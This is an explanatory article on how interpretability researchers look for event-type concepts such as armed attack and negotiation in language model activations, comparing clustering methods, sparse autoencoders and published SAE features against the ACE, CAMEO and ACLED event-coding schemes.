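# Identifying event-level concepts in the internal representations of language models

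## What counts as an event-level concept in a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. As it processes text, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers study which properties of the text those numbers encode. Some of these properties concern wording, such as whether a word is a verb. Others concern what the text reports, such as an army shelling a town or two governments opening talks. An event-level concept is the model's internal representation, if it has one, of a category of event like "armed attack" or "negotiation". To count as one, the representation must hold across the many ways writers describe the same kind of event.

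### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It processes them through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes two steps inside a layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. In a news report, the activation on "truce" can therefore contain information about shelling mentioned ten words earlier. In models that generate text, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation on "shelling" cannot reflect a truce mentioned later in the sentence.

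Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" to mean a pattern or property that a model has learned to represent and that people can describe. Their examples range from words starting with "anti-" to legal terminology. Much work on extracting concepts assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If *h* is an activation vector of *d* numbers and *v* is a vector of length one in the concept's direction, the dot product *v·h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. A high value on a token means that the concept is strongly present there.

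A model seems to need far more concepts than it has dimensions. In *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another, so any additional directions must overlap with some of the others. Packing many concepts into fewer dimensions is called superposition. The activation is then roughly a sum, *h* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ, where *m* is larger than *d* and each *a* is the strength of one concept. Reading off the first concept gives *a*₁ plus a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with *v*₁. Suppose the directions for "armed attack" and "serious illness" have a dot product of 0.1. A text with illness at strength 5 will then show armed attack at 0.5, even though it describes no attack. Superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once and the overlaps are small.

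Superposition also explains why single neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward network, are poor candidates for concepts. Feldhus and Kopf note that one neuron often responds to inputs that have nothing visible in common. Researchers therefore look for better units using extraction methods such as sparse autoencoders. The units these methods find are called features, and "activation" also refers to how strongly a single feature responds to a token. Finding a feature does not establish that it matches a concept people would recognise, and such a match is hard to determine for events.

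### Word, entity, event type or topic

A feature that responds strongly to the sentence "Israeli and Lebanese envoys negotiated a truce in Geneva" might be tracking the word "truce". It might be tracking Geneva, which is an entity (a particular person, place or organisation), or negotiation, which is an event type (a category of happenings rather than a single one). Or it might be tracking the topic, Middle East politics, which can stay the same throughout an article while the events in it change. Testing the feature on other sentences can distinguish these possibilities.

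| Level | Example | Text that should activate the feature | Text that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "truce" | The brothers called a truce over the dishes. | Both armies agreed to stop firing. |
| Entity | Geneva | Geneva's trams run late on Fridays. | The envoys met in Oslo. |
| Event type | negotiation | Union and management bargained until midnight. | Geneva published its budget. |
| Topic | Middle East politics | Lebanon's parliament elected a speaker. | Union and management bargained until midnight. |

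Ordinary news reports are rarely enough to tell the four apart, because truces come out of negotiations and negotiations take place in cities like Geneva. A feature for any one of the four could respond to much the same reports. The sentence about the union is stronger evidence than another dozen reports of peace talks, since only a feature for negotiation would be expected to respond to it.

### How people already sort events

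Linguists and political scientists classified events long before anyone looked for them inside language models, and their terms also apply to language models. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) defines an event as "a specific occurrence involving participants". The participants are the entities involved in the occurrence, and the trigger is the word that most clearly expresses it. An event mention is a stretch of text that reports a particular event. For example, "Rebels shelled the port at noon" is an event mention of the type attack, with "shelled" as its trigger and the rebels and the port as participants.

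Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, point out that in real text a trigger may span several words ("blew up") or be split by other words ("set … off"), and that one event may be nested inside another, as in "the announcement of a merger". An event may also be part of a larger one, as when a peace negotiation includes a signing ceremony. In each of these cases, it is unclear where a method that examines activations token by token should expect to find the event.

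A text also doesn't determine how broad an event type should be. *ACCESS* (Vo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of causes and effects in everyday stories, distinguishes the mention in a particular text, a generalization that replaces its details with concepts, and an abstraction that groups generalizations with the same meaning. "A person need cash" and "a person need to get money" both fall under the abstraction of needing money. Software first grouped the generalizations, but ten human annotators then had to split and correct the groups, using eleven written scenarios to decide when different wording meant something different. Researchers face the same choice of breadth with "attack", "armed attack" and "artillery attack", any of which a model might represent.

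The ACE scheme counts something as an event only if it fits a fixed list of eight types and 33 subtypes. One subtype, Conflict.Attack, covers any violent physical act that causes harm or damage. Its participants are an attacker, a target and an instrument, and annotators also record time and place. Under the scheme's rules, the city in "the bombing in Baghdad" is the place of the attack, while the café in "the bombing in the café" is the target. "Three Palestinians were shot dead" contains two events, an attack triggered by "shot" and a death triggered by "dead". Contact.Meet applies only when people meet face to face, so a report that one carmaker is "in talks" with another does not get that label.

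Political scientists usually want a text to provide a record of who did what to whom, as Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) put it in *ConfliBERT*. *The Creation of CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations)* (Gerner, Schrodt and colleagues, 2002) introduced a framework for recording such events in the post-Cold War world. The version in the *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) has 20 broad categories, from public statements to mass violence, divided into numbered codes. Negotiating is 046, declaring a truce or ceasefire is 0871, and fighting with artillery and tanks is 194. Many of the codes cover statements about action. Appealing for military de-escalation, promising it, demanding it and refusing it each have their own code, although reports of all four might share most of their vocabulary.

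CAMEO coders also have to consider the event a word describes, not just the word. According to usage notes hosted by Parus Analytics, they code a "murder" as fighting when the killing happens during an attack or a military engagement, as when a policeman dies in an assault on a patrol, but they don't code murder in the ordinary legal sense.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a project that monitors political violence around the world, sorts events at three levels of detail. The broadest level has three disorder types: political violence, demonstrations and strategic developments. The middle level has six event types: battles, protests, riots, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, and strategic developments. The most detailed level has 25 sub-event types, such as "armed clash" or "air/drone strike". Ceasefires and peace talks share one sub-event type, "agreement",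 under strategic developments.

### Why the lists disagree

ACE, CAMEO and ACLED agree on central cases, such as infantry storming a town, but classify other events differently. A coup is a kind of attack in ACE, but ACLED puts it under "other" within strategic developments. Riots are demonstrations in ACE and protests in CAMEO, while ACLED has a separate type for them. A strike without a rally is a demonstration in ACE and a protest in CAMEO, but ACLED does not record it as a protest. Peace talks by video link count as a negotiation in CAMEO but not as a meeting in ACE, which requires meetings to be face-to-face.

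Lists of event types partly reflect their purpose. Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* describes a scheme built for studying mediation, with extra subcategories for that subject. The scheme's designers also merged categories from an older scheme, WEIS, when software could not reliably tell them apart. The list therefore partly reflects the limits of the coding programs of the time, and a modern language model might well distinguish the merged categories. Lists also change over time, as when ACLED revised its event types and added sub-events.

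The schemes also differ in what they count as one event. ACE annotators mark the trigger, the word or words in a sentence that express the event, so an ACE label identifies particular tokens whose activations can be examined. ACLED's researchers record what happened between particular actors at one place on one day. They combine related actions, for example by including shelling during a ground battle in a single "battles" record. An ACLED label therefore applies to the whole incident and doesn't indicate where in the text a feature should respond.

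No single list of event types is the correct standard for judging a model. If a feature responds to peace talks held by video link, that counts as an error under ACE's "meet" label but not under CAMEO's "engage in negotiation". It is sensible to choose a definition before looking at the feature, and to treat disagreements on borderline cases as weaker evidence than failures on central ones.

### Three passages for testing

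Three invented passages will serve as test cases from here on.

**Passage A:** "After three days of shelling, envoys from both sides met in Geneva and agreed to a truce."

**Passage B:** "She won her battle with cancer after a long campaign of treatment."

**Passage C:** "By dawn the bridge was gone and forty families had crossed the border."

Passage A describes two types of event, armed attack and negotiation, in one sentence, so a method that gives each passage a single label will miss one of them. A feature for armed attack should activate at or after "shelling", and a feature for negotiation at or after "met". The meeting took place in Geneva but the shelling did not, and a model could represent both events yet link the city to the shelling.

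Passage B is about cancer but uses the vocabulary of war ("won", "battle", "campaign"). Brandt and colleagues list metaphorical language among the persistent difficulties of event coding, along with texts that describe several events at once. A feature that responds as strongly to Passage B as to a report of fighting probably tracks words rather than events. A weak response is harder to interpret, because overlap between feature directions could cause it.

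Passage C implies an attack but contains no trigger for it. Most people reading it in a war report would conclude that someone had destroyed the bridge and that the families were fleeing, though the sentence doesn't rule out a flood. A feature for armed attack that doesn't activate here is therefore not clearly wrong, and one that does may be activating because of the surrounding article or a learned association between lost bridges and war. The passage shows whether a feature tracks only what a report explicitly describes or also what a reader would infer from it.

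Applying the written rules to the passages gives roughly the following codes, though a trained coder might dispute some of them.

| Passage | ACE | CAMEO | ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attack ("shelling") and Meet ("met"); no type for the truce | 194 (artillery), 046 (negotiation), 0871 (truce) | Agreement; the shelling is remote violence, or a battle if both sides fired |
| B | No attack | None | None |
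| C | No attack, since damage alone does not count; perhaps Transport for the families | No clear code, since the text names nobody who destroyed the bridge | "Other", if fighting displaced the families |

### Why a correct label is not enough

The quickest way to find out whether a model can recognise an armed attack is to ask it. *Decompose, Enrich, and Extract! Schema-aware Event Extraction using LLMs* (Shiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompt contained definitions from the ACE scheme and a few labelled sentences similar to the one being tested. In the paper's illustration, given a sentence about a bus bombing in Haifa, GPT-4 correctly returned an attack with the trigger "bombing". But the prompt already defined an attack and included a sentence about bombings in Bali with the same word marked as the trigger of an attack. GPT-4 could have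 found the answer by matching the new sentence to the old one.

Muki and Owolabi (2026) ran a larger test in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, using language models to sort ACLED's short descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into its six event types. The sample had 1,000 events per country, half involving state forces and half non-state groups. They prompted four general-purpose models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. These models, all small by 2026 standards, were chosen for speed and cost. For comparison, they trained two other models for the task on 81,104 ACLED records from Africa.

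The prompted models chose the right type for 62 to 70 percent of the Cameroonian events and 65 to 79 percent of the Nigerian ones, while the specially trained models reached 94 to 97 percent. Gemma, one of the prompted models, labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles (about 18 percent) as violence against civilians, but never made the opposite mistake on 362 attacks on civilians. Such one-sided errors would be expected from a model whose concept of violence against civilians is consistent but broader than ACLED's. A model's label, right or wrong, therefore does not prove whether the model has an event concept.

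Muki and Owolabi also inserted short phrases into the descriptions and counted how often the label changed. Adding "violating human rights" to Cameroonian reports changed the label in four of six cases (66.7 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 96 percent. The Nigerian results are more certain. Adding "unprovoked" to those reports changed 21.1 percent of 114 labels, compared with 4.4 percent for neutral edits such as changing Monday to Tuesday. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models respond more to how an event is framed than to what took place. The result for "unprovoked" supports this conclusion, since the word doesn't indicate who was attacked. "Violating human rights" is a less clean test because it hints at civilian victims, so a human coder might also be unsure of the label.

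The models' own explanations help little. When Llama changed a label, its stated reason also changed 97.7 percent of the time, but the explanation cited the inserted phrase as the cause in only 18.2 percent of cases. High accuracy also leaves room for doubt. For AfroConfliBERT, one of the two specially trained models, Muki and Owolabi estimated which token most influenced the decision in each of 20 events. It was an action verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60 percent of them and a punctuation mark in the other 40 percent. The sample is small, but the classifier apparently relied partly on formatting, even though it is right more than 90 percent of the time.

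A model can label an event correctly without a separable concept of it. It can rely on the topic or on words that usually accompany the category. It can apply definitions given in the prompt, without computing the category when it reads the same report without that prompt. Or it can represent ambushes, raids and skirmishes separately and group them as "battles" only when it produces the answer. Muki and Owolabi examined only the inputs and outputs of the prompted models, so their results do not show how the models reached their labels. Perfect scores from a stronger model would not show this either.

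A separable concept would be a direction or feature in the model's activations that rises on the shelling in passage A and stays low on the cancer sentence. It would do this across many wordings, and while the model is only reading the text, without being given a list of categories. To find one, researchers have to examine the activations themselves.

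## Grouping similar activations into event categories

If a model represents armed attacks consistently, its activations on "shelled", "ambushed" and "raided" should lie close together. Clustering algorithms group nearby points, so a researcher can run text through a model, cluster the activations and read each group to see what its members share. The researcher does not need a list of event types in advance, but still has to choose what to cluster. Most studies have chosen single words, which are poorly suited to representing event types.

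### Clustering words in BERT

Much of this work goes back to *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022). BERT, a small model by today's standards, predicts missing words and reads a sentence in both directions. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues ran 250,000 news sentences through it and kept one activation per word at each of its 12 layers, averaging over the pieces when BERT had split a word. The sentences contained about 5 million words, too many for an algorithm that compares every pair of activations, since even 200,000 activations need about 400 GB of memory. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 of the 5 million.

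The algorithm starts with each activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, choosing the pair whose merger adds least to the total spread within clusters. For clusters with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members and means *m*₁ and *m*₂, the added spread is

*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖²

so small clusters with similar means merge first. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer. The result is a hard clustering, meaning that each occurrence of a word belongs to exactly one cluster.

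Occurrences of the same word can fall into different clusters because activations depend on context. For example, decimal numbers formed two neighbouring clusters, one for percentages and one for sums of money. The metaphorical "battle" in passage B might also fall outside a cluster of military battles, but the study did not test metaphors.

Three annotators read 279 of the final layer's clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 clusters (87 percent) meaningful. The criterion was loose, since a shared word ending was enough. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) presents an annotation platform built around the procedure. Annotators see each cluster as a word cloud and judge whether it is meaningful and whether it belongs with its neighbour. The platform suggests a label when the cluster fits a known linguistic category.

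### Matching clusters to human categories

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a cluster as a match if 90 percent of its tokens carried the category's label. This rule measures precision (the share of a cluster's members that fit the label) but not recall (the share of all fitting words that the cluster contains). A cluster of 20 words for attacks would match even if another 500 such words were scattered across other clusters.

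In the final layer, 30 percent of clusters matched a part of speech, 23 percent a pattern of capitalisation and 10 percent a tag from a general scheme of word meanings. The clusters that matched nothing were of three kinds:

- Some combined existing categories, such as a cluster of verbs in several different forms.
- Some were meaningful but had no counterpart in the schemes, such as a cluster of compound words.
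- Some had no pattern that people could identify.

None of the schemes was a list of event types, so a cluster for armed attacks could easily have matched none of them. If the cluster contained both nouns and verbs, it would also have failed the part-of-speech test.

The annotators' own labels come closer to events. They labelled one cluster "activism: demonstration", and its words include "Attacks", "Clashes", "Ceasefire", "Cops" and "Counterfeiting". Because these cover both fighting and its end, the cluster looks more like a topic than an event type. The annotators also noted in the full label that the words are capitalised and come first in the sentence. The frequency filter may partly explain the capitalisation. Lower-case "attacks" almost certainly appears more than ten times in 250,000 news sentences, so the filter would have removed it and kept the rarer capitalised form.

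### Why single words cluster by grammar

The distance between two activations reflects every difference between them, not just event type. Suppose that a difference in part of speech adds 9 to the squared distance and a difference in event type adds 4. The squared distance is then 4 between "attacked" and "negotiated" but 9 between "attacked" and "bombardment", so the two verbs merge first. Grouping activations by distance can therefore miss event types even when the model represents them well.

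Clusters in newer models also often reflect grammar. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) clustered 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at every layer of several models and used another language model to classify the clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 45 percent of clusters were grammatical and 46 percent concerned meaning. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 40 percent. Most of the remaining clusters were mixed, and mixed clusters became more common in later layers. The clusters concerning meaning included topics and named entities, so the share that captured event types could be very small.

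Categories of meaning emerge more clearly when grammar does not vary. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, clustered 1,049 nouns such as "robin" and "chair" using more than 40 models, and compared the results with 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. However, in most models, how central an item was to its category correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with how typical people rated it. The items did not include events, but if the same holds for them, the mentions nearest the centre of an "attack" cluster may not be the clearest examples of attacks.

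Clustering more words does not reliably isolate events either. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaced repeated merging with 400 learned reference vectors and assigned each activation to the nearest one. This method handled 500,000 tokens with about 2.5 GB of memory, while the older method needed 229 GB for 200,000. On Qwen2.5-3B's activations for news articles, it found a conflict cluster containing "militias", "insurgents" and "detainees". These words name participants in a conflict rather than events, and the cluster might equally well represent the topic of war.

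To find event types, researchers need to cluster units that contain more of the event. One option is to cluster single activations that each represent a whole text. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) included the activation on a marker that BERT-style models use to summarise a text, and obtained clusters of whole sentences. But most of the models had been trained for tasks such as judging film reviews, and the final-layer clusters largely reflected those tasks. Another option is to cluster event mentions.

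### CLUE: clustering event mentions

Maitra, Kwon and Li (2026), in *CLUE*, present a method for finding event types in a collection of text and naming them. It works as follows:

1. A parser extracts verb-object pairs from each sentence, such as "set – record", and drops very common verbs.
2. BERT turns each pair, together with its full sentence, into one vector. The sentence helps to distinguish setting a record in tennis from setting a record on a turntable.
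3. The method creates up to five variants of each mention by hiding the verb and having BERT fill the gap, so that "strike" might replace "hit".
4. Further training pulls each mention towards its variants and pushes it away from other mentions. The loss is max(*d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + 0.75, 0), where *a* is the mention, *p* a variant, *n* another mention and *d* the distance. It reaches zero once *n* is at least 0.75 further from *a* than *p* is.
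5. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each to the nearest centre.
6. GPT-4 Turbo names and defines each cluster after reading the five sentences nearest its centre. Clusters with similar names and definitions are then merged.

Steps 2 to 4 address the problem of grammar. Changing the verb while keeping the rest of the sentence trains BERT to rely less on the exact word. On ACE, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.43, compared with 0.29 without the variants, 0.35 using only verb-object pairs, and 0.37 using only sentences.

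The main tests used ACE, the Wikipedia dataset MAVEN and the news dataset RAMS, and compared CLUE with an earlier method, CEO. The table also gives the word overlap between CLUE's names and the reference names, where 1 means the names are identical.

| Dataset | Event types | CLUE F1 | CEO F1 | Name overlap, reference labels in prompt | Name overlap, no labels in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
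| ACE | 33 | 0.417 | 0.240 | 0.882 | 0.358 |
| MAVEN | 168 | 0.320 | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.276 |
| RAMS | 139 | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.203 |

CLUE outperforms the earlier method on all three datasets, but it was given some information about the correct answers. Although the clustering uses no event labels, the number of clusters was set to 1.5 times the true number of event types. In the version that produced these F1 scores, the naming prompt also included the correct labels for the five sentences. Without those labels, name overlap on ACE falls from 0.882 to 0.358, which is still higher than CEO's 0.210.

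The F1 scores also partly measure naming. When the older model GPT-J chose the names, F1 on ACE was 0.320 instead of 0.417. On a chance-corrected measure of how well the groupings agree, CLUE scored only slightly higher than CEO on ACE (0.31 against 0.28) but much higher on RAMS (0.62 against 0.25). The scoring used only broad types, and ACE's "Conflict" type includes both attacks and demonstrations, so the ACE scores do not show whether CLUE can tell them apart.

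CLUE has a more basic limitation as evidence about event concepts inside a model, because step 4 changes BERT's activations to make the clusters clearer. The result shows that BERT can learn to group event mentions without event labels, but not that it already grouped them before this change.

### "Use-Conventional-Force" or "Attack"?

In one ACE cluster, GPT-4 Turbo chose the name "Conflict: Use-Conventional-Force", while most of the sampled sentences had the reference label "Conflict: Attack". Maitra and colleagues treat the two as similar in meaning and suggest that the new name could serve as a more specific subtype. This is reasonable if only the names are considered, since shelling a town is both an attack and a use of conventional force. A strict comparison of words would penalise CLUE for a difference in phrasing.

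The sentences do not fit this label. Four of the five concern weapons of mass destruction or North Korea's nuclear programme, and the fifth describes malfunctions at a plant. None reports an attack, and nuclear weapons are by definition not conventional. In one sentence a North Korean newspaper is "blasting Washington", meaning criticising it. The human annotator's name for the cluster, "nuclear, weapon/conflict", fits much better.

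The name and the reference label are therefore both wrong for these sentences. The cluster seems to have formed around a topic, and comparing the two could not reveal this. Other sentences in the cluster may report attacks, but these five were the nearest to its centre, and the method uses such sentences to represent the whole cluster.

### Clustering ACLED reports

Whole reports are easier to compare with political scientists' codes, since ACLED codes incidents rather than words. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) clustered ACLED's descriptions of events in the Philippines from February 2021 to February 2024. They converted each description into a vector and found the direction along which the vectors varied most. Two clusters along that direction gave the cleanest separation.

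They then looked up the ACLED codes in each cluster. In one, the most common codes at the three levels of detail were "political violence", "violence against civilians" and "attack". In the other, they were "demonstrations", "protests" and "peaceful protest". Although the clustering didn't use these codes, the strongest pattern in the vectors roughly matched a distinction that human coders make.

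The two clusters match ACLED's event types only coarsely, since there are six types. Tian and colleagues also report only the most common codes, not how many events were placed in the wrong cluster. Differences in wording could explain much of the split, because descriptions of protests and killings share little vocabulary.

The vectors also came from a separate embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts each text into a single list of numbers. The study was mainly about how language model agents spread news, and those agents ran on a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The clusters therefore provide no evidence about the agents' internal activations. They also don't show which words in a description led to its grouping, or whether any model represents attacks and protests separately as it processes text.

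### Passage A has two events

Passage A, in which envoys met and agreed to a truce after days of shelling, shows a weakness in each of these approaches. Clustering single words could separate "shelling" from "met", but it might well group "shelling" with "truce", since BERT's demonstration cluster contained both "Clashes" and "Ceasefire". CLUE can give a sentence several labels, but it looks for verbs with objects, so it would probably extract "agree – truce" and miss the shelling, which appears only as a noun.

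If passage A reports both fighting and talks but has only one vector, hard clustering assigns it to just one of those categories. Suppose the fighting cluster is centred at (1, 0), the talks cluster is centred at (0, 1), and passage A is at (0.52, 0.48). Its squared distance is about 0.46 from the fighting centre and 0.54 from the talks centre, so the algorithm assigns it to fighting. A slight rewording that moved it to (0.48, 0.52) would switch the assignment to talks, although both versions report the same two events.

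Fuzzy clustering allows a token to belong to more than one cluster. Specht and colleagues give each token a degree of membership in every cluster, and the degrees need not add up to one. Mechanistic topic models similarly describe a document as a mixture of themes. With fuzzy clustering, Passage A might score 0.5 for fighting and 0.3 for talks, but a report of one event could get the same scores if the method cannot classify it confidently. Fuzzy clustering also leaves out much of the text, since only 45 percent of tokens belonged to any cluster in the median case.

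Clustering describes an activation by its position relative to groups of other activations. But under superposition, an activation is a sum of many concepts, so the activation for passage A can strongly represent both armed attack and negotiation. Detecting both requires a method that breaks the activation into its parts.

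## Finding event features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a set of thousands. Several features can be active on the same token, so the activation on "truce" in passage A could show both armed attack and negotiation, whereas hard clustering would assign it to only one cluster. An SAE learns its features from the activations alone, so it doesn't need a list of event types. Researchers have published many features with labels such as "ceasefires" or "rebel groups", but on inspection most of these look more like words or topics than event types.

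### How an SAE breaks up an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the common design, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *p*) + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

- *h* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt version.
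- *E*, the encoder matrix, has *M* rows, one per feature. The dot product of a row with the activation gives that feature's score.
- *p* is a list of *d* numbers that the encoder first subtracts from *h*, and *b* contains one number per feature that raises or lowers its score.
- ReLU turns negative scores into zero, so a feature is either off or positive.
- *z* is the resulting list of *M* strengths.
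- *D*, the decoder matrix, has *M* columns, one per feature. Each column is the direction that the feature adds to *ĥ* when it is active.
- *c* is a baseline that is the same for every token.

*M* is usually much larger than *d*. With so many features to choose from, an SAE could rebuild activations from hundreds of small contributions that mean nothing to a person, so training has to keep most of *z* at zero. One way is to penalise the total strength, using the loss

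*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, is a constant *λ* times the sum of all the strengths. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. The columns of *D* normally have a fixed length of one. Otherwise an SAE could halve every strength and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also makes strengths slightly too low. If a feature's true strength is 2 and *λ* is 0.2, the loss (2 − *z*)² + 0.2*z* is lowest at *z* = 1.9.

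The other common way is TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* highest scores on each token:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*E*(*h* − *p*) + *b*))

This avoids the bias towards low strengths, but it allows as many features for a comma as for "truce" at the end of passage A. A variant called BatchTopK shares the allowance across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. None of these uses information about which tokens are adjacent in the text, unlike Temporal SAEs, a later variant designed for concepts that last over many words.

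### Conflict and talks in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with (1, 0) as the direction for "conflict" and (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for "talks". An activation with 2 parts conflict and 1 part talks is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Plain dot products with the two directions give 2.6 for conflict and 2.2 for talks, although the true amounts are 2 and 1. The directions overlap by 0.6, so each reading includes 0.6 times the amount of the other concept. As a result, a report of fighting alone, at (2, 0), gets a talks reading of 1.2, higher than the reading of 1 for a report with one part talks and no conflict.

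An encoder can correct this because its rows don't have to equal the decoder's columns. With the row (1, −0.75) for conflict and (0, 1.25) for talks, the activation (2.6, 0.8) gives exactly 2 and 1, and the report of fighting alone gives 2 and 0. The talks row has zero weight on the first dimension because conflict could account for any value there. In a real model, superposition prevents any set of rows from cancelling every overlap, so the correction is only approximate.

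Event types that often occur together cause a different problem, which better arithmetic does not solve. If the training text is full of reports on peace processes, with conflict and talks in the same 2:1 proportion, a single feature with the direction (0.96, 0.29) could reconstruct (2.6, 0.8) at a strength of about 2.72. Separate features for conflict and talks need a total strength of 3. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature has the lower L1 penalty, and TopK with *K* = 1 allows only the single feature. The SAE might then learn "war with talks under way" and leave the two separate features off. The loss would favour the combined feature whether or not the model used it as a concept, though it might be a sensible one.

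An SAE with too few features can also mix other concepts into the features it learns. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with one feature on artificial activations built from two concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature matched the first one. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, in 20 percent of cases, the feature also contained the second at about a quarter of the first one's strength. When the two merely tended to occur together, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When they tended to occur apart, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty did not help.

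An SAE with enough features for both correlated concepts separated them correctly, but SAEs for real language models almost certainly have fewer features than the model has concepts. Chanin and colleagues found some mixing of correlated concepts in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at every size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and much more at 4,096 and below. If the same happens with events, a conflict feature might respond weakly to trade talks between countries at peace.

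### Published features for war and peace

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, gives each feature a label written by a language model, a list of promoted words and the share of tokens on which it is active. The promoted words are those whose chance of coming next rises most if the feature's direction feeds straight into the model's output. This calculation skips the remaining layers, so it is more informative for features near the end of a model.

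Many of the clearest examples come from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, by Joseph Bloom, describes 12 SAEs trained on the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE has about 25,000 features for activations of 768 numbers, and training used an L1 penalty and 300 million tokens of web text. The table lists five GPT-2 features beside five from newer models. Its last column is a judgement based on the other three, since only tests on new sentences could show whether it is right.

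| Model and layer | Label | Promoted words | Share of tokens | Looks most like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 3 | terms related to ceasefires and truces in conflict situations | ceasefire, truce, treaty | 0.015% | A word and its synonyms |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | mentions of ceasefires in conflict contexts | negotiated, treaty, Pact | 0.307% | An event type or a topic |
| GPT-2 small, negotiations | references to peace negotiations and diplomacy | Nato, diplomatic, Lavrov | 0.575% | A topic |
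| GPT-2 small, rebels | references to rebel groups and their activities | factions, rebels, shelling | 0.030% | A kind of participant |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | news articles related to military conflicts and political events | Hezbollah, ceasefire, Nato | 2.004% | A topic |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | diplomatic negotiations, peace talks, and political agreements between nations or groups | dialogue, peace, roach | 0.061% | Possibly an event type |
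| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | references to historical events related to peace negotiations | Continental, 177, Revolution | 0.028% | One historical period |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 | concepts related to conflict and warfare dynamics | Bacon, plet, Foot | 0.017% | Unclear |
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | the war and conflict | conflict, war, contest | 0.058% | A family of nouns |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 12 | references to war and military conflict | war, guerra, oorlog | 0.163% | A word in several languages |

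One of the two ceasefire features is active about twenty times as often as the other. The simplest explanation would be that GPT-2 starts with the word "ceasefire" and builds up a broader concept of making peace. Similar features at other layers partly fit this explanation. They are active on 0.007 percent of tokens at layer 2, 0.013 percent at layer 4, 0.032 percent at layer 6 and 0.035 percent at layer 7.

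However, the layer 11 feature is probably not a broader version of the others. The features at layers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 all promote "ceasefire", "truce" and "treaty", and they all suppress "Lear" and "Leary". Since those two names have no obvious connection with ceasefires, their presence in all five features suggests that the five SAEs found nearly the same direction. "Lear", "Leary" and "truce" are absent from the layer 11 feature, which instead promotes "negotiations", "accord" and "Talks". It also comes just before the model's last layer, where activations largely reflect the next word. It might therefore be active wherever a word like "treaty" is likely to follow, including after "signed a", even when the text isn't about a ceasefire.

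The labels do not show whether the early features track a word or an event. One language model labeled the layer 2 feature 'instances of the word "ceasefire" in various contexts', and another labeled it "references to ceasefires and truces in conflict situations". Testing the feature on the earlier sentence "Both armies agreed to stop firing", which contains neither "ceasefire" nor "truce", would help show which label is more accurate.

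The other GPT-2 features are easier to classify. The war-reporting feature is active on one token in 50, far too often for a single event type, and it promotes names from unrelated conflicts, such as "Hezbollah" and "Rohingya". The rebel feature promotes "shelling", but most of the words it promotes name participants, as did those in the conflict cluster from Qwen2.5-3B. The negotiations feature promotes "Jinping" and "Lavrov" and seems to concern international diplomacy, so it would probably not activate on the earlier sentence about a union bargaining with management.

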